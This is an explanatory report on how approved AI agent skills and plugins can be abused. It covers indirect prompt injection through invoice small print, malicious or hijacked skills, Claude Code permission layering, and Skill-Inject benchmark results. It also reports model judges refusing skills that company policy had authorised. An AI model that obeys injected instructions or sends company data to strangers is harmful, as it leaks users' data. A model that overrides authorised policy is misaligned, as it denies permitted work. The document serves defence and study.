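# Why approved skills and plugins can still be abused when an AI agent runs them

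## Skills, plugins and the agents that run them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read, write and act for a user. A new agent can handle files and run programs, but it has no information about how a particular company books its expenses or checks its contracts. Organisations supply that information through skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and through plugins, which bundle skills with other components. In many companies, an administrator reviews these extensions before employees' agents may use them. The review determines which extensions an agent may run, but the language model chooses when to run one and on what input. Much of the trouble with approved extensions arises because these decisions are made separately.

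Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models in October 2025 (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025) and published the format as an open standard that December. Other vendors quickly adopted it, with Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the first. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that by 20 December OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent. According to Le Goff, in *Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot*, Anthropic now counts more than 70 platforms that support skills and is moving the format's governance to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

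### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, is ordinary software that turns some of that text into action. At the start of a task, the program sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with, such as "read file" and a file name. The program carries out the call, perhaps after checking a permission rule or asking the user, then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

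A model's context window is the text it is processing at any moment. It contains the user's request alongside web pages, emails and the output of earlier tool calls, and the model has no separate channel for instructions.

Some tools come with the agent program. The most powerful is usually the shell, a command interpreter that can start other programs on the machine. Other tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface introduced in November 2024.

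### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that must give the skill's name, in at most 64 characters, and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, in at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow the header and are written in ordinary language, with no restrictions on format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

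The model reads a skill in stages because space in the context window is limited. At startup, the agent program puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, which takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If the model judges that a description fits the task, it reads the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the reference files only when the task requires them. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a PDF form. The model calls the shell to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, finds a mention of a second file about forms, and reads that too before starting work. It would not read the second file if the request didn't involve a form.

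The model can run a skill's scripts without reading them. The PDF skill, for example, includes a small program that lists the fields in a form. The model can run it through the shell and receive the list without the source code entering the context window. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because running code takes less computation than generating the same result token by token, and the code behaves the same way each time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe the drawback that the agent acts on a result without seeing what produced it. A human reviewer can read the script beforehand, but normally nobody reads it at run time.

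The optional "allowed-tools" field in the header directly affects security because it lets an author list tools that the agent can call without asking the user. The specification describes the field as experimental, with support that may vary. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the list when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it, so the same skill can run with different permissions in two products from one company. Willison cited this field as one example when he called the specification heavily under-specified.

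### The invoice skill

In a hypothetical example, a company's finance department has a skill that reads supplier invoices, enters them in the accounts and emails a summary. An administrator has read every file in the skill's folder, found nothing wrong and approved the skill.

| Part of the invoice skill | What it holds | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Header of SKILL.md | The name, and a description: "Reads supplier invoices, enters them in the accounts and emails a summary" | All of it, in every session |
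| Body of SKILL.md | The steps, from finding new invoices to sending the summary | All of it, once the model picks the skill |
| Reference file | Account codes for each type of expense | Whatever the task requires |
| Extraction script | Code that turns a PDF invoice into text and amounts | Only the output |
| Template | The layout of the summary email | All of it, when the model writes the email |

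The skill relies on four tools. The agent reads the shared folder where invoices arrive, runs the extraction script through the shell, makes entries through an MCP server connected to the accounting system, and sends the summary with an email tool. The data include the company's ledger, its list of suppliers with their bank details, and the invoices themselves, which people outside the company wrote. The author intended the data to go to the accounting system and the finance team's mailbox, but the email tool accepts any address.

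### What a plugin adds

A plugin is an installable bundle that may hold skills, commands, hooks, sub-agents and MCP servers. The main agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which is a second agent with its own instructions. According to Anthropic's technical reference for Claude Code plugins, sub-agents that arrive in a plugin cannot bring their own hooks, MCP servers or permission mode, for security reasons.

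Hooks run without a decision by the model. A hook is code that the agent program runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session, the moment before a tool call or a change to a watched file. In Claude Code, it can run a shell command or send the details of the event to a web address. Hooks can also block tool calls, so they can serve as a safeguard. A plugin's MCP servers start automatically too, as soon as a user or administrator enables the plugin. Claude Code also has an experimental component called a monitor, a background command that runs for the whole session and passes each line of its output to the model. Monitors run outside any sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach), and disabling the plugin mid-session does not stop those already running.

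If the finance department packaged the invoice skill as a plugin, the plugin could also include the accounting server and a hook that logs every ledger entry. An administrator who approved the plugin would be approving both the server's code, which runs when the model calls it, and the hook, which runs without a call from the model.

Until August 2026 each vendor had its own plugin layout. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common format that GitHub published on 6 August with AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a maintainer the same day. The format covers skills and MCP servers, while hooks stay in a folder specific to each product. According to the standard's own site, Agent Plugins, each product controls installation and permissions, and administrators can set their own limits within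 it. The same plugin can therefore run in different agents under different rules.

### Calls that nobody wrote in advance

A developer who uses an ordinary software package writes each call to it, naming the function and its arguments. The call stays in a file where colleagues can review and test it. The program may process hostile data, but the data do not determine which function runs next unless the program has a flaw.

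The model writes the invoice skill's calls during the task, based on the user's request, the instruction file and any outside content it has read so far. If the user asks it to process new invoices, it may run the extraction script once for each file. For a disputed bill, it may start by looking through old ledger entries and drafting an email, a sequence no reviewer will have seen.

Li and colleagues formalise the choice of a skill as a function r(q, mᵢ), where q is the user's request and mᵢ is the name and description of skill i. The function equals 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not, and the model determines which by interpreting the two texts. They write 𝒜 for all the actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, starting other programs) and 𝒟ᵢ for the actions declared in skill i's description and header. The specification does not require 𝒟ᵢ to be complete, nor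 does it require an agent program to restrict the skill to the declared actions. For the invoice skill, 𝒟ᵢ covers reading invoices, making ledger entries and sending a summary, while 𝒜 may include sending the supplier list to a stranger.

The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, which share only a name with today's bundles, were more restricted. Each had to list its operations in a typed manifest, the model could call only those operations, and the code ran on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues treat this design as the standard that later designs fell short of, but they grant that its restrictions contributed to its end, because authors needed programming skills and a list of remote calls could not express a long office procedure. They also note that the size of 𝒜 depends on the deployment. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but can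 run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option.

Limiting an agent's actions controls only part of a skill's influence. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a skill makes an agent do from what it adds to the agent's context, where its instructions and examples shape the model's reasoning before any tool call. A check on tool calls can stop a forbidden email, but it is much less likely to catch a permitted ledger entry that the model made for a bad reason.

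### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a supplier adds small print to an invoice, asking any AI assistant that reads the document to end its summary with a pancake recipe. When the agent extracts the invoice's text, the small print enters the context window along with the amounts, and the finance team receives a summary ending with a recipe that nobody in the company asked for.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text. A given model may well ignore the pancake request, but Pan and colleagues hold that agents cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data when both share one context window. Skills have no separate channels for the two. Li and colleagues compare the situation with databases,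 where programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as part of the query.

Several defences mark outside text as data or train models to ignore any instructions in it. These may help with an invoice, which shouldn't contain instructions for the agent. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that such defences fit skill files badly, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. A defence would have to identify which instructions are harmful, and that can depend on the company. In their example, a skill for making presentations includes a "design principle" that directs the agent to back up every document to an outside server. This is theft unless the company has approved the server, in which case it is a routine backup.

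### Four ways an approved extension can do harm

Discussions of unsafe skills often fail to distinguish four situations that need different remedies. Pan and colleagues use a threat model that covers all four, and the invoice skill can illustrate each.

The extension may be malicious from the start. Suppose the invoice skill's author hides an instruction that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address. If the administrator misses it, the company's suppliers' prices and bank details leak. The company assumed that the publisher was honest or that review would catch a dishonest one. Anthropic warned of malicious skills in its launch post and advised users to install only from trusted sources and to audit anything else. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one community marketplace to steal credentials.

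A good extension may change after approval. Even if the administrator properly reviewed an honest version, somebody can later take over the author's account and publish an update with the same hidden instruction. The company then runs a version the administrator never reviewed, and the theft can reach every customer whose copy updates.

An attacker can also abuse an extension through its input, without changing the extension itself. For example, a supplier could send an invoice containing instructions to attach other suppliers' recent invoices to the reply. The agent has permission to open those files, so it complies, and the supplier learns what the company pays the others. The skill's files are unchanged since the administrator approved them. The mistake was to assume that an invoice could only give the agent facts, not instructions.

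Finally, the agent may misapply a good extension without any attacker being involved. Suppose an employee asks it to deal with a folder from the auditors. The folder holds copies of last year's invoices, so the agent runs the invoice skill, and the company's books now show debts it has already paid. The company had relied on the agent to use the skill only for the kind of task the reviewer had in mind. Pan and colleagues include such accidents because agents do not behave the same way on every run and may take an unsafe step toward a legitimate goal.

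After an incident, an investigator can check the approved files for malicious instructions and compare those files with the ones that ran. Neither check will find anything if an attacker steered the agent through an invoice or if the agent made a mistake, so the investigator has to examine the record of what the agent read and which calls it then made. That record may also be inconclusive. If an invoice asks for payment to a new bank account and the agent updates the supplier's details, the record looks the same whether the supplier has changed banks or a fraudster wrote the request.

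## Who approves what, and how the layers combine

Several people's decisions allow an agent to change a supplier's bank details. An author wrote the invoice skill, a catalogue's maintainer listed it, and an administrator approved it. The finance team may have added its own rules, and the employee may have told the agent to stop asking for approval before each ledger entry. Each person acted at a different trust layer, a level at which someone determines what an extension or an agent may do.

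### Six trust layers

The layers can involve up to six people. In a small company, one developer might write a skill, list it in the company's marketplace (the catalogue from which employees install extensions) and approve it as administrator.

| Trust layer | Who decides | What they decide on | How long the decision lasts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The author or company that releases the extension | Its instructions, code and requested tools | Until the next release | Who will use it, and with what data |
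| Marketplace | The catalogue's maintainer | Which extensions to list, and where to fetch them | Until the maintainer changes the entry | Whether an extension suits a particular company |
| Organisation | An administrator | Which marketplaces, plugins, MCP servers and rules apply to employees | Until the administrator changes the policy | What each task will involve |
| Project | Anyone who can change the project's shared files | Rules, hooks and plugins for everyone on the project | Until someone changes the files | Whether each member would accept them |
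| User | The employee | What to install, which folders to trust and how often the agent must ask | From one session to indefinitely | What the model will do under those choices |
| Single action | The employee at a prompt, or the author of a rule | One tool call, or every call that fits the rule | From one call to indefinitely | What the call will lead to |

People make the first five decisions before the model writes the call, so only a check on the individual action can depend on the call's arguments, such as an email's recipient.

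At the marketplace layer, an administrator who approves a catalogue also relies on its maintainer's later choices. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists version tracking and automatic updates among a marketplace's functions. According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a catalogue entry can point to a plugin stored in a GitHub repository or in npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and can fix the exact version to fetch. The plugin's code may therefore belong to someone the administrator has never dealt with.

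An extension can also skip a layer of approval. Anthropic documents that Claude Code can load a plugin from a folder placed among the user's skills, without a marketplace or installation step. If a colleague sends an employee such a folder, no catalogue maintainer has looked at it. However, a plugin in a project's skills folder loads only after the user agrees to trust the project.

Approval of one component can extend to others. Red Hat (2026) describes trust in Claude Code plugins as transitive: a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches an MCP server. Similarly, if an active plugin requires another one, Claude Code enables the second plugin too, even if its publisher meant it to stay off by default.

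### How Claude Code combines permission rules

Claude Code reads settings from five levels, which Anthropic ranks from highest to lowest:

1. managed settings, which an administrator deploys and users cannot override
2. settings that the user passes when starting a session
3. the user's own settings for one project
4. the project's shared settings, which the team keeps with its files
5. the user's settings for all projects

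If two levels give different values for the same option, the program normally uses the value from the higher level. A team's shared file therefore overrides a preference an employee has set for all projects, although the employee can restore that preference for the team's project at level 3. For a few security options, the program keeps the stricter value even if it comes from a lower level.

Permission rules work differently because the program merges them across levels. Each rule names a tool and may narrow down how the agent can use it. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the program ask the user first, and an allow rule is a pre-approval that lets the call run without a question. Let D, K and A be the sets of calls that match at least one deny, ask or allow rule at any level. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives a fixed order of checks, which for a call c works out as follows:

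- If c ∈ D, the program blocks the call.
- If c ∈ K but c ∉ D, the program asks the user.
- If c ∈ A but c ∉ D ∪ K, the program runs the call.
- If c matches no rule, the outcome depends on the type of tool and the permission mode.

A deny rule from either an administrator or an employee overrides the other's allow rules. But an administrator's allow rules alone do not limit what is permitted, because employees and project teams can add their own. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes an option that makes the program ignore every permission rule outside the managed settings. This prevents those additions, but it also discards any deny rules that employees wrote to protect their own files.

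Employees can add allow rules without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves an allow rule in the user's settings for that project, and the rule stays in place in later sessions. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, the program can save up to five rules. The same choice for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

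The main strength of these rules is that Claude Code, the agent program, enforces them. Text in a skill or an invoice may change what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code permits. If an administrator denies access to the payroll tool, Claude Code will block a call to it even if the small print on a supplier's invoice leads the model to attempt one.

The program can only apply rules to actions it recognises, though. A rule that denies access to a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands for reading files, but not a separate script that opens the file itself. The invoice skill's extraction script opens files this way, so a deny rule on the payroll folder would not stop it from reading payroll data. Anthropic also warns that rules that try to restrict a shell command's arguments are fragile, because the same command can be written in many ways.

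For these cases, Anthropic recommends turning on the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. The sandbox also restricts programs those commands start, including the extraction script. It applies only to the shell tool, so it does not restrict a plugin's hooks.

### Permission modes

If a call matches no rule, Claude Code runs it without asking when it is one of a fixed set of read-only commands. Otherwise, the user's permission mode determines what happens.

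In the default mode, the program asks for permission the first time the agent uses each tool. The "acceptEdits" mode lets the agent change files in the working folder without a prompt. The "plan" mode limits it to reading and exploring, and "dontAsk" refuses anything that wasn't approved in advance. In "auto" mode, a second software check compares each action with the user's request and replaces most prompts. The "bypassPermissions" mode skips the prompts, except for a last safeguard against deleting the whole disk or home folder. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

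The last two modes give the agent the most freedom, so it matters who can turn them on. Claude Code now ignores both in project settings, whether shared or personal. Until version 2.1.257, a project's settings file could turn on bypassPermissions. Users can still choose either mode in their general settings or when starting a session, unless an administrator has disabled it.

### An administrator's control over plugins

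Administrators can use managed settings to give Claude Code an allowlist of plugin marketplaces or to block particular ones. According to Anthropic, the program checks the blocklist before downloading anything and again at each update. Blocking a marketplace therefore also cuts off updates for employees who had already added it.

Other options limit what Claude Code loads. With managed-only MCP servers, employees may still configure servers, but only those on the administrator's allowlist will work. With managed-only hooks, Claude Code blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins, but still loads hooks from any plugin the administrator requires employees to use.

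That exception matters because a hook can block an individual tool call, force a permission prompt for it, or skip the prompt. Suppose the invoice plugin contains a hook that approves every use of the email tool. If no deny or ask rule matches, the agent sends the summary without asking the employee, because the plugin's publisher chose to skip the prompt. A reviewer who reads only the skill's instructions would miss the hook.

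Anthropic doesn't let a plugin's sub-agents set their own permission mode, which prevents a publisher from supplying a sub-agent that works with fewer permission prompts than the user has chosen. It also bans hooks and MCP servers in a sub-agent's file, but this achieves less because the plugin can include both elsewhere.

### Where managed settings do not apply

Administrators can deliver managed settings in several ways, including through Anthropic's web console, their own company's device-management software or a file on each computer. If a computer receives managed settings from more than one source, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores almost everything in the others.

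Suppose the company has placed a file with 40 deny rules on every laptop, and a second administrator later uses the web console to set the default model. The console ranks above the file, so the program stops applying the 40 rules. It shows no warning, although its status page lists the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to combine the sources by turning on a "merge" option, which is off by default.

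The rules that apply also depend on the type of session. Finance staff may prefer Cowork, an agent for office tasks in Anthropic's desktop app, which is built on Claude Code. A Cowork session never fetches policy from the web console. By default, a session on the employee's computer reads the policy stored on that device, but a remote session runs on Anthropic's machines, where there is no device policy. A company could therefore approve the invoice skill assuming certain rules apply, and employees could then run it in sessions where those rules don't apply.

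Mistakes in the policy can also weaken it, though Anthropic has limited the damage. The program drops an invalid entry and enforces the rest. If the allowlist of MCP servers is invalid as a whole, the program admits no servers until someone corrects it. The program discards a blocklist that is invalid as a whole and gives a warning, because otherwise it would have to block servers the administrator never named.

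### GitHub and OpenAI

GitHub's controls for its Copilot agents resemble Anthropic's, including the names of several settings. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of an option that limits plugin installation to marketplaces the company has listed, and described it as removing the risk that users install untrusted plugins. The option doesn't restrict what a plugin from a listed marketplace does with an invoice.

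Administrators can also install or block individual plugins for everyone. GitHub treats the company's plugin settings as a baseline, and approved settings for particular teams can add to it, so a finance team might have access to a marketplace that other employees lack. A company that has approved a marketplace still has to decide which MCP servers to allow. Because plugins can carry these servers, GitHub advises companies to use a separate allowlist that approves or blocks each one by address, command or name.

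OpenAI's Codex has an equivalent of Anthropic's managed settings file, which PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* identifies as requirements.toml. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a post on Vaughan's personal blog, describes two controls in the version of Codex released in August 2026. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask. The sandbox covers a whole session, so a company cannot give the accounting plugin network access while denying it to a text formatter in the same session. Vaughan suggests running trusted and untrusted plugins separately.

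Claude Code can make somewhat finer distinctions. The names of a plugin's MCP tools include the plugin's name, so a rule can single them out. A rule for a shell command doesn't include the name of a plugin or skill, so if an employee permanently approves a command while using the invoice skill, the approval also covers the same command when another skill prompts it.

OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises plugin publishers to request only the access they need, to make sure users understand when they grant permission to change data, and to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. This advice is sensible, but a company that installs a plugin still has to find out whether the publisher followed it.

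### What Agent Plugins 1.0 declares

A common plugin format could have told the company what access each plugin needs. The Agent Plugins specification does not do so. Its manifest, the file that describes a plugin, may contain ten fields:

- the version of the specification
- the plugin's name, version and description
- its author, homepage, source repository, licence and keywords
- extensions, a space for data that only a particular product uses

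None of these is for permissions. If a publisher adds a "permissions" field anyway, a product that follows the specification must report and ignore it. A publisher could list permissions under extensions, but other products would not act on them.

The specification contains some security rules. A product must refuse to load a plugin file that lies outside the plugin's folder, and a plugin must connect to remote servers over an encrypted connection. The first rule prevents a plugin from passing off someone else's file as its own, but it doesn't limit what the plugin's programs can open once they run. The specification states that this rule is not a sandbox.

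The "allowed-tools" field in a skill's header is the closest thing to a permission declaration. It lets some calls run without a permission prompt but doesn't block any others, so an administrator can't treat it as a complete list of what the skill will do.

The standard's designers deliberately left permissions out. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, leaves each product to handle permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, and checks on the publisher's identity and the code's origin. He adds that finding a package is separate from trusting or running it. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend the same choice by arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users.

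That is a good reason to leave enforcement to each product, but a weaker reason to omit a declaration. A publisher could state that the invoice plugin needs the ledger and one mailbox, and each product could decide how to enforce that limit. Without a shared field, a reviewer has to work out the plugin's needs from its instructions and code, and has no standard place to record them.

Moving a plugin between products can also remove a safeguard. Suppose the invoice plugin contains a hook that blocks email to unknown addresses. Other products ignore the product-specific folder that holds the hook, but they can still load the skill and the MCP server. The plugin would then run without a protection it had when an administrator reviewed and approved it in the first product.

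### One email through six layers

In this example, an employee asks Claude Code to process the week's invoices. The agent extracts the amounts, enters them in the accounts and calls the email tool, which comes from an MCP server. The model has written the recipient, subject line and summary.

The publisher had decided what the skill should do, including sending a summary at the end. The marketplace's maintainer decided which copy of it employees would receive. The administrator approved both the skill and the email server for the finance department's agents. The finance team found it tedious to answer a prompt for every summary, so it added an allow rule for the email tool to the project's shared settings. The employee trusted the project folder, which put the team's rule into effect, and kept the default permission mode.

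Claude Code now checks the call and finds no deny or ask rule. The team's allow rule matches, so the email is sent without a prompt. Claude Code's documented rules for MCP tools name a server or a tool, so this allow rule covers every recipient. It allows an email to the finance team's mailbox, as intended, but also one to a stranger's address that small print in an invoice led the model to write. The stranger would then receive the company's figures without anyone breaking a rule, because nobody had to decide whether this summary should go to that address.

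The administrator could have prevented this in two ways. A managed ask rule for the email tool would have overridden the team's allow rule and given the employee a chance to notice the wrong address. A hook that compares recipients with an allowlist would have blocked the email without relying on the employee's attention. Both options require the administrator to recognise in advance that the recipient needs checking.

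### The argument from approval

To infer from a skill's approval that it is safe when an agent runs it, a company has to accept six premises. They make up the argument from approval:

1. The review judged the extension correctly.
2. What runs is what was reviewed.
3. The extension holds no more permission than its task needs.
4. The agent runs it only for the purpose, and on the kind of input, that the review assumed.
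5. Approved parts stay safe together.
6. A person or a rule stops what remains.

Therefore, the extension is safe when the agent runs it.

For the invoice skill, the first premise holds only if the administrator understood the instructions and the extraction script and was right to find nothing wrong. The second fails if an update reaches employees before anyone reviews it. The third fails if the script can open payroll files when it only needs invoices. The fourth fails if the agent enters last year's invoices from the auditors' folder as new debts, or if it follows instructions in a supplier's small print. The fifth might fail if a second approved skill publishes reports on the company's website. Neither skill is dangerous alone, but an agent that uses both could publish the suppliers' prices.

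The sixth premise concerns harm that the first five failed to prevent. A perfect check on every action would make the other premises unnecessary, but vendors don't promise one. Anthropic recommends using permission rules and the sandbox together because each covers cases the other misses. A company therefore depends on all six premises to some degree. It is most exposed when two fail at once, as happened with the misdirected email, when the agent followed an instruction from an invoice after the team had removed the prompt that might have caught it.

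The trust layers let an administrator review code, pin a version, limit permissions and require prompts, and each of these controls supports a particular premise. No control in the products described here supports the fourth premise. The administrator may have assumed that the skill would read only new invoices from known suppliers, but neither the skill's header nor the plugin's manifest has a field for that assumption, so the agent program cannot check whether it holds.

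## What a review of a skill can establish

The argument from approval assumes that the review judged the extension correctly. Reading every file carefully enough to judge it takes time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent two person-months labelling 500 skills by hand for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 skills in June 2026 on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. At that pace, one person would need more than 21 years to label them all, so marketplaces leave most of the reviewing to software.

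### What each kind of review observes

| Kind of review | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | The stated purpose, the instructions and the code, and whether they fit together | What an agent will do with them |
| Static scan | Known patterns in the files, such as code that reads a password and contacts a server | Harmful requests in ordinary language |
| Model-based screening | The meaning of the instructions, and whether the code matches them | Facts about the company that are not in the files |
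| Sandboxed trial run | The files, programs and network addresses the agent used in that run | Anything the agent did not do in that run |

Manual reading involves judgement as well as attention. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 ClawHub skills separately, without seeing any scanner's results, and then settle their disagreements. The reviewers flagged a skill if they found a definite concern that deserved a closer look. A skill that could run commands or read passwords could still pass if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards seemed adequate. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

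A static scanner examines files without running them. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one that searches for dangerous commands, encoded data and unusual combinations of code libraries. It also traces whether code could read a secret and send it somewhere, and compares the code with what the skill claims to do. They tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones they had created. The scanner caught 26 of the 28 that stole data but only 5 of the 12 that relied on prompt injection. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because code that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or someone's work. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that attackers can also evade static scanners.

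Language models are better than static scanners at spotting harmful requests in plain language. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark on which static scanners caught 21% to 35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while model-based detectors caught up to 98%. Both kinds can check only the content they are set up to read. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 packages with harmful instructions in images. No scanner flagged more than four of the packages, and most alerts were about material also found in the clean versions. An administrator who relies on such a scanner still has to inspect the images.

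In a sandboxed trial run, an agent uses the skill to attempt a task in an isolated environment. The system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) logs the agent's actions, the programs it starts, its network traffic and any changes to files. It blocks dangerous actions but records each attempt, so the run can expose a skill's purpose without causing damage. A clean record from one run does not show that the skill is harmless, because the agent chooses which instructions to act on. If the administrator tests the invoice skill only on ordinary invoices, the agent may never use its instructions for credit notes.

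### Instructions that are safe in one company and harmful in another

Some instructions are hard to judge even when the reviewer understands every word. In the example from Schmotz and colleagues, a presentation skill backs up documents to an outside server, and its text would be the same whether or not the company had approved that server.

A reviewer who sees only the skill must give a single verdict for every company. If the skill is harmless in company A but harmful in company B, that verdict will be wrong for one of them. A more capable reviewer has the same problem, since the missing information is about the company.

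That information includes the agent program as well as the owner of a server, because the same skill can have different powers in different products, as Xiong and Zhang note. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats trust in a skill as a relationship between its declared purpose, the authority it asks for and the setting in which the agent works. The invoice skill's summary is harmless if only finance staff read the mailbox, but it becomes a leak if the company has also given a supplier's bookkeeper access.

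A marketplace reviews each skill for thousands of companies, so it cannot know all their settings. An administrator knows one company's servers, mailboxes and rules, which is a good reason to repeat the review in-house. But reviewers can recognise much malware without that knowledge. Koc and colleagues cite an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, including some that stole passwords. No company would authorise password theft, so a marketplace can reject those skills for everyone.

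### The Skill-Inject benchmark

Schmotz and colleagues published Skill-Inject in February 2026 to measure how agents respond to both kinds of instruction. They inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills for work ranging from document editing to healthcare, then gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. The benchmark has 202 pairs, each with an injected instruction and a task. In 76 pairs the instruction is plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. The other 126 pairs use 41 instructions whose harm depends on the setting, including the file backup.

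For the context-dependent instructions, the researchers ran each agent under three conditions. In the first, it received no policy. In the second, the system prompt contained a policy authorising the action, so refusing counted as a failure to do the job. In the third, the policy included a warning that the action broke the company's rules, so going ahead counted as a security failure. The tests covered 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own agent program. A separate model checked the agents' output, files and command histories to determine what they had done.

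With no policy, the agents carried out the context-dependent instructions in 41% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. The results for seven of the models show how little a policy changed this:

| Model | No policy | Authorising policy | Warning policy | Authorising minus warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 89.7% | 66.9% | 22.8 points |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 70.3% | 79.0% | 54.3% | 24.7 points |
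| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% | 17.3 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 3.2 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 33.1% | 38.1% | −5.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 38.8% | 33.1% | 5.7 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40.6% | 41.3% | 42.4% | −1.1 points |

An agent that always followed company policy would carry out 100% of the instructions with authorisation and 0% with a warning, a difference of 100 points. The largest difference among the 12 models was 24.7 points. Warnings reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's rate the most, by 20.5 points, but reduced Sonnet 4.5's by only 3.6 and did not reduce Haiku 4.5's. Even with a warning, every model carried out at least about a third of the instructions.

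Opus 4.5 followed the instructions less often when a policy authorised them than when the model was given a warning. In one run it completed the user's task but refused the added step, calling the policy "malicious content injected to appear authoritative". The researchers suspect that an official-sounding message urging compliance made the model more wary. They had not tuned the wording, so the model might comply more often with a company's real policy.

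The agents were less cautious about scripts than about written instructions. Context-dependent injections succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 53.8% when it was in the text of SKILL.md. For plainly harmful injections, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it first. An administrator therefore cannot skip reviewing the invoice skill's extraction script on the assumption that the agent will check it.

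Overall, plainly harmful instructions succeeded in 36% to 75% of single runs. When the researchers varied the skill, the task and the position in the file for 36 of these instructions, between 72% and 97% worked at least once, depending on the model. This is another reason to distrust a single clean trial, because the agent may refuse an instruction during the review and follow it later in an employee's session.

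### Language models as reviewers

Schmotz and colleagues also asked eight models to screen the skills before use. Each model read the files and had to say yes or no to recommending the skill. The table gives the share each model recommended, based on 68 pairings of a skill with a context-dependent instruction.

| Judge | Clean skill | Instruction added | Instruction added and authorised | Effect of authorisation |
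|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 10.3% | 63.2% | +52.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 17.6% | 63.2% | +45.6 points |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 35.3% | 67.6% | +32.3 points |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 16.2% | 42.6% | +26.4 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 7.4% | 4.4% | −3.0 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% | 14.7% | 10.3% | −4.4 points |
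| Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 1.5% | −4.4 points |

Most of the judges passed clean skills and rejected altered ones, but Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more than half of the clean skills. The last two columns show that the judges had difficulty taking context into account. Opus 4.5 rejected all but one of the 68 cases even though the company's policy authorised the action. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini accepted more of the authorised cases than any other judge, but it also accepted more than a third of the altered skills when there was no authorisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two conditions best, so a model can make some use of a policy when it reviews a skill.

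The yes-or-no format also put the judges at a disadvantage, because without a policy, the right answer about the backup skill is that it depends on who runs the server. A company could use a cautious judge to choose which skills a person should read, but if the judge made the final decision, employees would lose skills that the company had deliberately authorised.

### Results on newer models

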